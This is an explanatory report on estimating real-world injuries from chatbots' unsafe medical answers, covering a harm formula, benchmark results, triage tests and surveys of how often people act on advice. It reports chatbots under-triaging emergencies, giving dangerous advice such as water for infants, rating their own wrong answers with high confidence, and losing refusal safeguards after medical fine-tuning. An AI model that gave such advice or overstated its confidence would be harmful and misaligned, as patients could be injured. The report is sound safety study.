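# Estimating the real-world harm caused by unsafe medical answers from AI systems

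## What has to happen before a medical answer injures someone?

Most chatbots now run on large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text. People ask chatbots about symptoms, medicines, test results and treatments. Hundreds of millions do so, according to the computer scientist Reiter in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*. Some of the replies are unsafe, meaning that what they say or leave out could injure a person who followed them. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) puts the share at 5% to 13%, depending on the chatbot.

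That percentage measures unsafe answers, most of which probably injure nobody. Several things have to happen between the answer and an injury, and any of them may not happen. Estimating the real harm requires estimating how likely each step is and how the same people would have fared without the AI system.

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old man feels tightness in his chest after moving furniture. He describes it to a chatbot, which replies that he has probably strained a muscle and should rest, then go to hospital if the pain has not gone in two hours. The reply is unsafe because chest tightness at his age can mean a heart attack, which needs an ambulance at once. Advising less urgent care than a condition needs is called under-triage.

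The reply has not harmed him yet. He may distrust it and call an ambulance anyway, or his wife may call one for him. If he does rest, the outcome depends on the cause of the pain. A strained muscle will heal, and the bad advice will have done no harm. If a clot is blocking an artery to his heart, the delay kills heart muscle, and the result may be anything from slight damage to a fatal cardiac arrest. How much harm the reply caused also depends on what he would have done without a chatbot.

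ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, similarly treats an error as a hazardous situation, not yet a harm. Haimerl and Reich (2025) apply the standard to machine learning in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*. They calculate the probability of harm by multiplying the probability that an error occurs by the probability that harm follows from it. For medical answers, the second probability needs to be split again, because the reader decides what to do with the answer before any injury occurs.

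### The chain as a formula

Written out in full, the chain is:

Expected harm = N × unsafe share × uptake × injury rate × severity

N is the number of medical answers that people receive in a given period. Each answer is an exposure, meaning that a person receives or sees a piece of health information. The unsafe share is the fraction of those answers that could injure someone who followed them. Uptake is the share of exposed people who change what they do because of the information. The injury rate is the share of people acting on the information who suffer physical or mental injury as a result. Severity is a weight for how bad the average injury is.

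The formula extends a standard definition of risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the starting point for *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. It multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success.

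Rating the severity of harm requires agreed terms, and medicine has had trouble agreeing on them. Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues (2009), in *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*, cite one survey that found 17 definitions of "error". The World Health Organization tried to standardize the terms in its *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009), which sets out five degrees of harm.

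| Degree | Outcome for the patient |
|---|---|
| None | No symptoms, and no need for treatment |
| Mild | Mild symptoms or a small, short-term loss of function; little or no treatment |
| Moderate | A need for further treatment or a longer hospital stay, or long-term harm or loss of function |
| Severe | A need for life-saving or other major treatment, a shorter life expectancy, or major long-term harm |
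| Death | On the balance of probabilities, the incident caused the death or brought it forward in the short term |

An unsafe answer that the man with chest pain ignores, or follows without being harmed, would be what WHO calls a no-harm incident. Cooper, Williams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* that WHO's definition of harm includes psychological harm, but its grades of harm are based only on physical outcomes. Their revised scale counts lasting psychological difficulty that needs specialist treatment as severe. This matters for chatbots because the harm Reiter finds in the limited evidence so far is largely to mental health. The 2018 paper's example of a death is close to the invented case. A patient with vomiting and a rash rang an out-of-hours service, and a doctor diagnosed a viral illness over the telephone. Within 90 minutes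 the patient had deteriorated and was in an emergency department, where doctors diagnosed meningococcal septicaemia, a bacterial infection of the blood.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that people receive 10 million medical answers in a year and that 5% are unsafe, which makes 500,000 unsafe answers. If 10% of the recipients act on them, 50,000 people do something they should not, or fail to do something they should. If 1% of those people are harmed, there are 500 injuries. Say that 400 are mild, 90 moderate and 10 severe. Adding them up requires weights. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026), which presents a medical test for AI systems, for example, counts a moderate harm as 8 mild ones and a severe harm as 24. With those weights, the total is 400 + 720 + 240, or 1,360 units of mild harm. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because they kept the ranking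 of AI systems stable, and did not ask patients whether 24 mild injuries are as bad as one severe one.

Because the formula multiplies its factors, the uncertainty in each one compounds. If uptake is between 3% and 30%, and the injury rate is between 0.3% and 3%, the same 500,000 unsafe answers lead to between 45 and 4,500 injuries. Measuring the unsafe share more precisely would not narrow that range.

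Tests of AI systems mostly report the share of answers that are unsafe and their potential harm, meaning the injury that experts think likely if someone followed the answer. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which examines real conversations from four countries of the Global South, uses separate scales from 1 to 7 for the likelihood and severity of harm. Its example of the top likelihood score, "virtually certain", is an instruction to stop taking prescribed medication immediately. Harm can be that certain only if the patient follows the instruction, so this kind of score can't be used to estimate how often patients follow unsafe advice.

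### Errors of commission and omission

An answer can be unsafe because it recommends something harmful (an error of commission) or because it fails to recommend something the person needs (an error of omission). WHO gives the example of a bowel-cancer programme that starts by testing stools for hidden blood. Going straight to a colonoscopy is an error of commission, and failing to arrange the stool test is an error of omission. The reply to the man with chest pain contains both errors, since it recommends rest and does not tell him to call an ambulance.

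Omissions are easy to overlook. In the test by Wu and colleagues, which uses cases that doctors had referred to specialists, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. That figure is partly due to strict marking, because the automatic grader often scored advice as missing when the answer only implied it. Wu and colleagues also accept that "error" may be the wrong word unless a doctor follows the plan blindly. A layperson seems more likely than a doctor to assume the plan is complete.

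### When the factors move together

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors are unrelated. Anterola and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining the probability of each stage of a cyberattack as conditional on the success of all earlier stages. For medical answers, uptake likewise has to be measured for unsafe answers, and the injury rate has to come from the people who act on them. Figures for the average answer or user will make the estimate too high or too low.

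Absurd advice puts fewer people at risk than its content would suggest, because fewer people follow it. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies, five of them inaccurate, and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale how willing they would be to follow each one. Two accurate replies about chest pain scored 5.23 and 5.58, and an inaccurate one scored 3.75. A reply saying that heartburn is never dangerous and best ignored scored 2.44. A more plausible mistake, which attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration, scored 3.71.

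Readers seem to judge advice by its plausibility rather than its accuracy. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, ran an experiment with 1,502 American adults in which some of the advice was accurate but surprising, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux when the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Surprise lowered the advice's rating on a five-point credibility scale by 0.48 of a point in the chest-pain scenario and 0.20 in a scenario about diet. So readers are more skeptical of surprising advice when the stakes are high, but this leads them to discount good advice too. They also trust some bad advice. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites an MIT study in which people often trusted AI recommendations above those of clinicians even when the AI was wrong. Both experiments measured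 opinions about imaginary situations. Reiter sets such studies aside when looking for real-world harm, arguing that real patients care much more about the answer and probably bring their own knowledge and preconceptions.

Some users' circumstances can instead make injury more likely. People who are ill, live alone or have no doctor may ask a chatbot more often, have fewer people to question the reply, and suffer more when it is wrong. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Landrum and colleagues found that people who were more sceptical of medicine rated an "AI nurse" as slightly more competent, and earlier research links such scepticism to delaying doctor's visits and lacking insurance. But the correlation was weak (0.18) and did not appear for ChatGPT.

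The table uses invented numbers to show how much this can matter. The top two rows split 500,000 unsafe answers by how absurd they are. The bottom two split another 500,000 by who receives them, assuming that frail or isolated people are 10% of users but receive 40% of the unsafe answers.

| Group | Unsafe answers | Uptake | Injury rate | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd answers | 250,000 | 2% | 9% | 450 |
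| Plausible answers | 250,000 | 18% | 1% | 450 |
| Frail or isolated users | 200,000 | 20% | 4% | 1,600 |
| All other users | 300,000 | 5% | 0.5% | 75 |

In the top half, average uptake is 10% and the average injury rate is 5%, so multiplying the averages predicts 2,500 injuries, but the true total is 900. In the bottom half, average uptake is 6.5% and the average injury rate is 0.85%, which predicts about 280 injuries, but the true total is 1,675. A careful estimate therefore calculates the injuries in each group separately and adds the results.

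### Marginal harm

Everything so far concerns total harm, the injuries that follow when people act on unsafe answers. Some of those injuries would have happened anyway. Marginal harm is the harm that occurs minus the harm that would have occurred in the counterfactual, where the same people did not get the AI answer. Anterola and colleagues likewise subtract the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it.

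If 1,000 people having a heart attack received the same reply as the man with chest pain, they would be told to rest and to go to hospital if the pain lasts two hours. If the delay left 100 of them with lasting heart damage, the total harm would be 100 injuries. The marginal harm would depend on what those 1,000 people would otherwise have done.

| Without the chatbot, they would have | Injuries with the answer | Injuries without it | Marginal harm |
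|---|---|---|---|
| Rung for an ambulance | 100 | 20 | +80 |
| Found similar reassurance on the web or from a relative | 100 | 95 | +5 |
| Gone to bed and waited until morning | 100 | 130 | −30 |

In the bottom row, a bad answer prevents injuries, because two hours is a shorter wait than a whole night. The answer is still unsafe, and a better one would have prevented more injuries.

Uptake should count only people whose behaviour the answer changed, but a survey can usually establish only that people did what a chatbot advised, and some of them would have done the same without it. The added harm also depends on the type of error. An answer that fails to recommend an ambulance adds no harm for someone who would not have called one anyway, whereas an answer that recommends a dangerous dose can injure someone who would otherwise have taken nothing.

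Wu and colleagues ask "compared with what?" and included doing nothing as a comparison in their test. Doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst AI system. This comparison is useful, but it makes the AI systems look somewhat better than they should. A doctor had already thought each case worth taking to a specialist, so doing nothing was a poor choice from the start. Wu and colleagues also warn against reading their percentages as rates of real clinical events. Someone at home with a worrying symptom has other options too. Some may be better than a chatbot, such as phoning a nurse, and others may be worse. Reiter thinks that people who switch from TikTok to a chatbot for health information are probably safer for it.

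What would have happened without the AI system's answer matters even more when someone deliberately seeks a dangerous one. A jailbreak is an input designed to make an AI system produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Someone who goes to the trouble of writing one wants the information and may well look for it elsewhere if the system refuses.

### Average harm and rare catastrophes

In the first worked example, 10 million answers led to 500 injuries, so the chance that any one answer injured someone was 1 in 20,000. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the probability of harm depends on how one defines the event. A particular interaction usually has a low chance of causing harm, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because it accumulates over users and time. If one answer in 10 million leads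 to a death, a service that gives 10 million answers a year has a 63% chance of at least one death that year. At 100 million answers a year, at least one death is close to certain.

Harm that builds up in this way differs from a catastrophe, where a single cause injures many people at once. As Anterola and colleagues summarise them, laws on advanced AI in California and New York define catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Medical answers normally injure people one conversation at a time, but one model may serve millions of people, and a fault in it can repeat. For example, an update could lead a popular chatbot to misstate the safe dose of a common painkiller to everyone who asks over a weekend. If such a fault had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year and would injure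 100,000 people, its expected harm would be 100 injuries a year, a fifth of the everyday total in the worked example, but injury records from a year without the fault would not reflect that risk.

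## How often are ordinary AI answers to medical questions unsafe?

In published tests, the share of answers rated unsafe ranges from 0.2% to more than 60%. The tests used different questions, AI systems and definitions of "unsafe", and none of those described here used a representative sample of what people ask chatbots. Each percentage therefore applies only to the questions and models tested, and developers replace models every few months.

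### Questions that patients ask

The range of 5% to 13% comes from *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, by the physician Rachel Draelos and colleagues. They compiled 222 questions that people commonly type into a search engine, such as how to get rid of a headache or treat a baby's fever. In late 2024 they put each question to four chatbots through their public websites, with no further instructions. Fifteen doctors judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

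The doctors tagged an answer as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it. They tagged 5.0% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 13.1% from Llama 3.1 and 13.5% from GPT-4o, with Gemini 1.5 Flash in between. Several answers suggested giving water to babies, which can kill a young infant. Another recommended removing playdough from a child's ear with tweezers, which could puncture the eardrum.

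The doctors used a separate tag for answers that left out something important, and applied it to 18% to 22% of answers, depending on the chatbot. One of their examples is advice on a child's fever that leaves out that a feverish baby under three months old needs emergency care. Omissions like that can also injure a child, so counting the dangerous ones as unsafe would probably raise the unsafe rates.

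The figures are also uncertain. Only one doctor judged each question, so nobody knows how often a second doctor would have agreed. Claude's 5.0% is 11 answers out of 222, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%.

The chatbots rarely asked for more information before answering, and this was their most common fault. All four gave problematic answers about bleeding in pregnancy, where the right advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is. More often, they gave problematic answers to different questions, so a person's risk depended partly on which chatbot they used.

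### Questions that doctors ask

NOHARM, a test by Wu and colleagues, examines medical advice in much more detail, but its questions come from doctors. The researchers chose 100 cases across ten specialties from 4,356 written consultations from 2023 and 2024, in which primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care had asked specialists for advice about a patient. The researchers altered details so that nobody could identify the patients, then made ten variants of each case by changing facts that should not affect the advice.

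Each case has a list of things a doctor might do, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249 actions. Three doctors from a panel of 29 rated each action on a nine-point scale from clearly harmful to clearly necessary. An AI grader then checked which actions each system had recommended. Its verdicts matched those of doctors about as closely as doctors' verdicts matched one another. An error of commission or omission counts as severe only if all three doctors gave the action the most extreme rating.

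In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue. GPT-5.5's answer was to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer, which Wu and colleagues use as their example of a weaker one, was to go ahead at a slower rate, with drugs to dampen the reaction.

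Wu and colleagues report results for 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) attributes the 2.9% rate to the company's own tool for clinicians, which is not a chatbot that patients typically use. The clinical tools as a group outperformed the best general-purpose models, and every model did worse when irrelevant details of a case changed.

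The "do nothing" comparator's rate of 37% is the share of cases with at least one step that all three doctors considered dangerous to skip, because doing nothing can produce only errors of omission. If about four-fifths of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, in line with the overall figure, it skipped such a step in about 20 of every 37 cases that had one. On the same assumption, the best system did so in about 2 of every 37.

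These rates don't apply directly to questions from patients. Each question came from a doctor who included the relevant history and test results and was stuck enough to want a specialist. Patients usually ask easier questions, which should make errors rarer, but they describe their problems less completely, which should make errors more common. A doctor can also catch a mistake before it reaches the patient.

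Wu and colleagues studied that last step in a randomized trial of 101 American doctors. Each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases: two using conventional resources such as reference works and web searches, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but the doctors left out many of GPT-5.4's sound recommendations and still scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's own. The study scored only written plans, so it doesn't show whether any patient would have fared better.

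NOHARM also has a public leaderboard for newer systems. *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026) reports that Doximity's clinical tool beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on the test, but gives no error rates for any of them. Phull is Doximity's chief medical officer, and both Doximity and AMBOSS benefit if people believe specialized tools are safer than general chatbots.

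### Missed emergencies

The man with chest pain was in danger because the chatbot told him to wait. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of error in ChatGPT Health, the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately.

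In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of seeking emergency care. Those 64 answers cover only two conditions: a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a supplementary test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it made no such errors in 128 answers. It seems to have recognized textbook emergencies but often missed emergencies in patients who looked stable and could deteriorate quickly. In one asthma answer, it identified rising carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, then discounted it partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences".

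For minor complaints, 65% of answers recommended more care than necessary. ChatGPT Health's responses to suicidal thoughts were also inconsistent. A banner with a crisis helpline appeared in all 16 answers to a message in which a 27-year-old described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, but in none when the same message also included normal blood results.

According to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI says ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". This describes the product's intended use and is not an objection to the method. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that services with such disclaimers work as triage tools in practice, because people consult them about urgent problems anyway.

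Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) challenge the method in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The original test required ChatGPT Health to pick a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. They could not access ChatGPT Health in their region, so they gave the same four emergency vignettes, without the added variations, to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

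| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | One letter | 17% |
| Ordinary patient's message | Free text | 50% |
| Ordinary patient's message | One letter | 21% |

The free-text answers look much worse, but every one that counted as under-triage had told the patient to get care the same day. The graders had to use the four-point scale, and they put that advice in the category for 24 to 48 hours. In a separate experiment with another asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely.

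The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. On the four vignettes without the added variations, it made one error. The problem may still be real, since even same-day care may come too late for a severe asthma attack.

Tests of other chatbots also find missed emergencies, at lower rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers patients' questions about breathing problems. Each chatbot gave 50 answers to high-risk questions. ChatGPT-5.5 advised less urgent care than needed in 8% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. With so few answers, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

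Chatbots give users little warning when they make these errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to rate its confidence in its own advice. The ratings were high for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged, but also for 96% of answers overall.

Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), released on 1 October, includes newer models. The company generated summaries of 900 synthetic patients, of the kind a family doctor might see before an appointment. A model had to list possible diagnoses and could flag one as a serious concern. It was counted as missing a serious case if it flagged nothing or only something harmless.

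| Model | Serious cases missed | Benign cases flagged as serious |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% |

GPT-5.2 led an earlier version of the test. Models released since then raise fewer false alarms but miss about as many serious cases. Large and small models differ much more. Small models matter because anyone can download some of them and build products on them. Draelos and colleagues note that many health start-ups have chosen Llama.

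The unsafe answer rate for real patients is probably higher than the rate of about 2% reported for the best models. Cortico Health Technologies excluded cases whose correct answer was unclear from the summary, and those cases were harder. In an audit of an earlier set, 27.0% of answers to the excluded cases were unsafe, compared with 14.8% for the cases it kept. The audit relied mainly on AI reviewers, and Cortico Health Technologies sells clinical software.

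### Requests for dangerous information

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents MEDHARM, a set of 1,100 high-risk queries on subjects such as poisoning, overdoses and drug interactions. Many are requests for information that could be used to hurt someone, so even a correct answer can be risky. The safe response is to refuse, or to give general cautions and point the person towards help. GPT-5 judged whether each response contained unsafe medical content.

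The rates of unsafe responses ranged from 0.2% for GPT-5.3 to 62.7% for a small model with extra medical training. Among other large commercial models, GPT-5.5 gave unsafe responses to 4.1% of the queries, DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 7.8% and Grok-4.3 to 8.7%. An OpenAI model judged the other OpenAI models, which may have lowered their rates. Extra medical training sometimes badly weakened a model's safeguards. Llama 3.1 8B responded unsafely to 1.6% of the queries, but a version that other developers had trained further on medical material did so for 61.2%.

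Llama 3.1 8B is good at declining dangerous requests, but it missed 49.4% of the serious cases in MedSafe-Dx. A low score on MEDHARM is therefore not evidence that a model's ordinary advice is safe. MEDHARM also doesn't show what happens when someone tries to bypass the safeguards.

### Why the rates differ

The choice of questions alone has a large effect on the measured rate of harm. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) tested one small model, Ministral-14B, on three sets of medical questions and used the same five AI models to score all the answers for harm. The share of answers classed as "critical" was 2.9% for questions about biomedical research, 9.0% for questions from Indian medical entrance exams and 13.4% for questions in the style of the American licensing exam. The paper's definition of harm is unusually broad and includes breaches of privacy and unnecessary expense.

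Tests also probably contain a much higher share of dangerous cases than everyday use does. Suppose that 1 in 100 medical questions concerns an emergency, and that a chatbot under-triages 10% of emergencies and answers 3% of other questions unsafely. Out of 1,000 questions, it would give one unsafe answer to an emergency and about 30 to other questions. The one could still cause more injury than the 30 together, which a single overall percentage of unsafe answers would not show.

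Estimates also depend on who judges the answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had an independent doctor review a deliberately difficult sample of answers. They asked the doctor what level of urgency would have been appropriate in 15 disputed cases, and the doctor's choice fell within the range the original test accepted in only 6. Yet the same doctor rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as clinically safe. AI judges also disagree with one another. Among the five used by Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, one scored social harm, such as stereotyping, at about twice the group's average, and another scored factual errors at less than half the group's average.

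Each test also sets its own threshold and counts errors in its own way.

| Test | What counts as unsafe | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Draelos and colleagues | Any part of an answer that could harm a patient who acted on it | One doctor |
| Wu and colleagues | At least one severe error in the whole plan | Three doctors, unanimously, for each possible action |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Advice less urgent than the condition needs | Three doctors, who set the correct level |
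| Li and colleagues | Unsafe content in reply to a high-risk request | GPT-5 |

NOHARM's unanimity rule makes any single error less likely to count as severe. But each case has about 42 rated actions, so a system has many more chances to make an error than when it answers a short question about a headache.

All four tests assess a single reply, but real users can continue the conversation. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect real use to be more dangerous than their test, because patients leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues agree that patients describe their symptoms badly, but note that a chatbot can ask follow-up questions. In their study, 60% of free-text answers made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on something the patient was asked to check or report. A test that stops after one reply can't show whether the patient would have checked, or what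 the chatbot would have said next. Experiments in which laypeople talk to chatbots are better suited to answering these questions.

### Potential harm and observed harm

None of these tests followed a patient who acted on an answer, so they measure potential harm. For many errors, that is an upper limit on actual injuries, because the advice would hurt only a few of the people who followed it. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, recommended potassium-rich foods to someone who wanted to lower their blood pressure quickly. Eating them could stop the heart of a person with chronic kidney disease, but most people who ate more fruit and vegetables would be fine. Draelos and colleagues list the worst possible outcome for each of their examples and say it is not necessarily the most likely.

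The same applies to omissions. When a parent asked what to do about a swallowed penny, GPT-4o advised watching the child and calling a paediatrician. It did not ask whether the object might have been a button battery, which can kill. The omission is dangerous only if the parent is mistaken about the penny and would not think of a battery without being asked. Most parents who get that answer will be right about the penny.

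The total harm that chatbots cause can exceed potential harm, however, because some harm follows from answers that pass every test. A cautious answer can send a healthy person for medical tests and treatment that carry their own risks. A person may also misread good advice, or leave out a crucial symptom and receive a reply that answers the question correctly but doesn't fit their condition.

Harm can also build up over weeks of conversation, even if no single reply looks dangerous. Draelos and colleagues mention news reports of chatbots encouraging people's delusions. A chatbot could score perfectly on every test described here and still harm people this way.

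## How many people act on what AI tells them about their health?

The next factor in the formula is uptake, the share of people who change what they do because of a chatbot's reply. Tests of AI answers don't measure uptake because they end once the chatbot has replied. Researchers have studied it mainly through surveys and experiments. In surveys, people report what they did after using a chatbot. Surveys cover real illness, but they depend on people's memory and their own account of why they acted. In experiments, researchers give people an invented medical problem and record what they decide with and without help. Experiments can isolate the effect of the advice, but the participants don't have the illness they are making decisions about.

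### How many people ask, and how many follow up

KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, interviewed 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. In the past year, 32% had used an AI chatbot for health information or advice. Of all respondents, 29% had asked a chatbot about physical health and 16% about mental health. Far more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%). Many search engines now show AI-written summaries, so more people receive AI answers than look for them.

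Of 407 people who had asked a chatbot about physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other professional, compared with 42% of 234 people who had asked about mental health. The margins of error are 6 and 8 percentage points, respectively.

The 42% does not measure how many people acted on AI's answers. Someone who asks which tests a cholesterol check includes may have no reason to see a doctor afterwards, and someone with a real problem may have stayed away for reasons unrelated to AI. A more useful figure is that 16% of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care, which is more than half of those who asked about physical health. These people got an answer while still undecided, when it seems most likely to affect what they do. KFF's follow-up figure does not report them separately.

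In May 2026, KFF (2026) asked another 2,480 adults how often they use AI tools or chatbots "to find health information and advice". 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The full answers, which KFF published separately, were 7% every day, 13% at least once a week, 9% at least once a month, 31% occasionally and 41% never.

About 60% of adults say they use AI for health at least occasionally. Less than three months earlier, only 32% had reported any use in the past year. Use is growing, but hardly that fast. People are probably more likely to report use when "occasionally" is one of the options. Any estimate of how many people receive AI health advice depends on details like this, and so does the best-known estimate of how many act on it.

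### The 14 million skipped visits

*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a survey of 5,660 US adults. The polling company Gallup ran it between 27 October and 22 December 2025 with West Health, a group of non-profit organisations concerned with the cost of healthcare. A quarter of adults said they had used AI for health information or advice. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 14% said it had led them to skip a visit to a healthcare provider, which Raynes and Maese project to 14 million adults nationally.

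West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* gives the exact wording of the question. Gallup asked 2,407 people whether there had been a time when they "did not go see a healthcare provider you otherwise would have seen" because of information or advice from AI. This is much closer to measuring uptake than KFF's question, since it covers both AI's role in the decision and what the person would have done without it. But people don't always know what they would otherwise have done. Someone who was already inclined to stay at home may attribute the decision to the chatbot.

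The projection also looks wrong at first sight. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) puts the quarter of adults who use AI for health at just over 66 million people, and 14 per cent of 66 million is about 9 million.

The 14% probably applies to a larger group. Gallup also asked about specific topics, and West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* gives the results as shares of everyone who answered. Raynes and Maese give the same topics as shares of recent users. Dividing the first share by the second for a given topic gives recent users as a share of everyone who answered.

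| Topic in the past 30 days | Share of all adults | Share of recent users | Implied share of adults who are recent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition or exercise | 24% | 59% | 41% |
| Physical symptoms | 23% | 58% | 40% |
| Medication side effects | 18% | 46% | 39% |
| A diagnosis or medical condition | 15% | 38% | 39% |

Recent users seem to make up about 40% of adults, or roughly 105 million people, and 14% of that is close to 15 million. The question about skipped visits was answered by 2,407 people, or 43% of the sample before weighting, which is consistent with that 40% estimate. Apparently many people who said no to a general question about using AI for health information said yes when Gallup named a topic such as exercise or symptoms.

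The estimate of 14 million is about right if a recent user is anyone who asked AI about any of these topics in the past month, but it is not comparable to the 66 million. Sampling error is probably about two percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 12 to 17 million people. West Health says that 84% of recent users still saw a provider. That seems to be the share who answered no to the question about skipping a visit, which would include people who didn't need a provider that month.

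### When a skipped visit does harm

Skipping a doctor's visit counts as an action, and its consequences depend on the illness. Suppose three people each ask a chatbot about a symptom and decide not to see a doctor. The first has a sore throat that will clear up in a few days either way, so skipping the visit doesn't affect her health. The second has mild back pain. He is better off at home, because a doctor might have ordered a scan, found a harmless irregularity and sent him for further tests. He also saves the fee. The third has a changing mole that is an early melanoma, and the cancer may spread if she puts off the visit for six months.

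Gallup's question counts all three the same way. The answers also don't show whether a visit was cancelled or only postponed, because someone who stayed home in November may have gone in December. A two-week delay would matter little for the melanoma but a great deal for a heart attack.

People who use AI report benefits more often than danger. In West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information*, 19% said AI had helped them avoid an unnecessary test or procedure, and 22% said it had helped them catch a health problem earlier. Eleven per cent said it had given advice they thought was unsafe, and another 20% were not sure. These figures are weak evidence about actual safety, because patients usually can't tell whether a test was unnecessary, and people who recognised advice as unsafe presumably didn't follow it. The survey also misses the dangerous cases, in which bad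 advice sounded right, because those patients would have said the advice was not unsafe.

People don't seem to need to trust AI health information to act on it. Among Gallup's recent users, a third trusted it, a third distrusted it, and only 4% trusted it strongly. Yet 14% skipped a visit, so at least some of them must have done so without strongly trusting the answer. KFF found much higher trust, at 69%, among people who had used AI for physical health. This may be because KFF asked whether they trusted AI "a great deal" or "a fair amount", and its reported results include no neutral option.

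### People who can't easily see a doctor

Some people use AI because they have no good alternative. In the Gallup survey, recent users' reasons included wanting help outside normal hours (42%), not wanting to pay for a doctor's visit (27%), being unable to get access to a provider (16%), and being unable to pay for a visit (14%). Inability to pay was a reason for 32% of users in households earning less than $24,000 a year, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more.

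KFF asked about "major" reasons and got similar results. Cost was a major reason for 19% of users, and not having a regular provider or an appointment was one for 18%. The second figure was 38% among users under 30 and 6% among those aged 50 and over.

These barriers can either lower or raise an estimate of harm. Someone who can't afford a doctor isn't using the chatbot in place of one, so even mediocre advice may leave them better off, which lowers marginal harm. But nobody with medical training is likely to correct bad advice, which raises the injury rate. Neither survey shows which effect is larger.

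Multiplying averages would underestimate injuries if vulnerable people use chatbots more than others do, and the surveys give some evidence on whether they do. KFF found that insured and uninsured adults were equally likely to use AI for physical health, but 30% of uninsured adults had asked it for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. For physical illness, age would make the same calculation overestimate injuries. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use AI for physical health and then not see a doctor (21% of the whole age group, about twice the share of older adults), but they are also the least likely to be having a heart attack.

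### An experiment with AI advice

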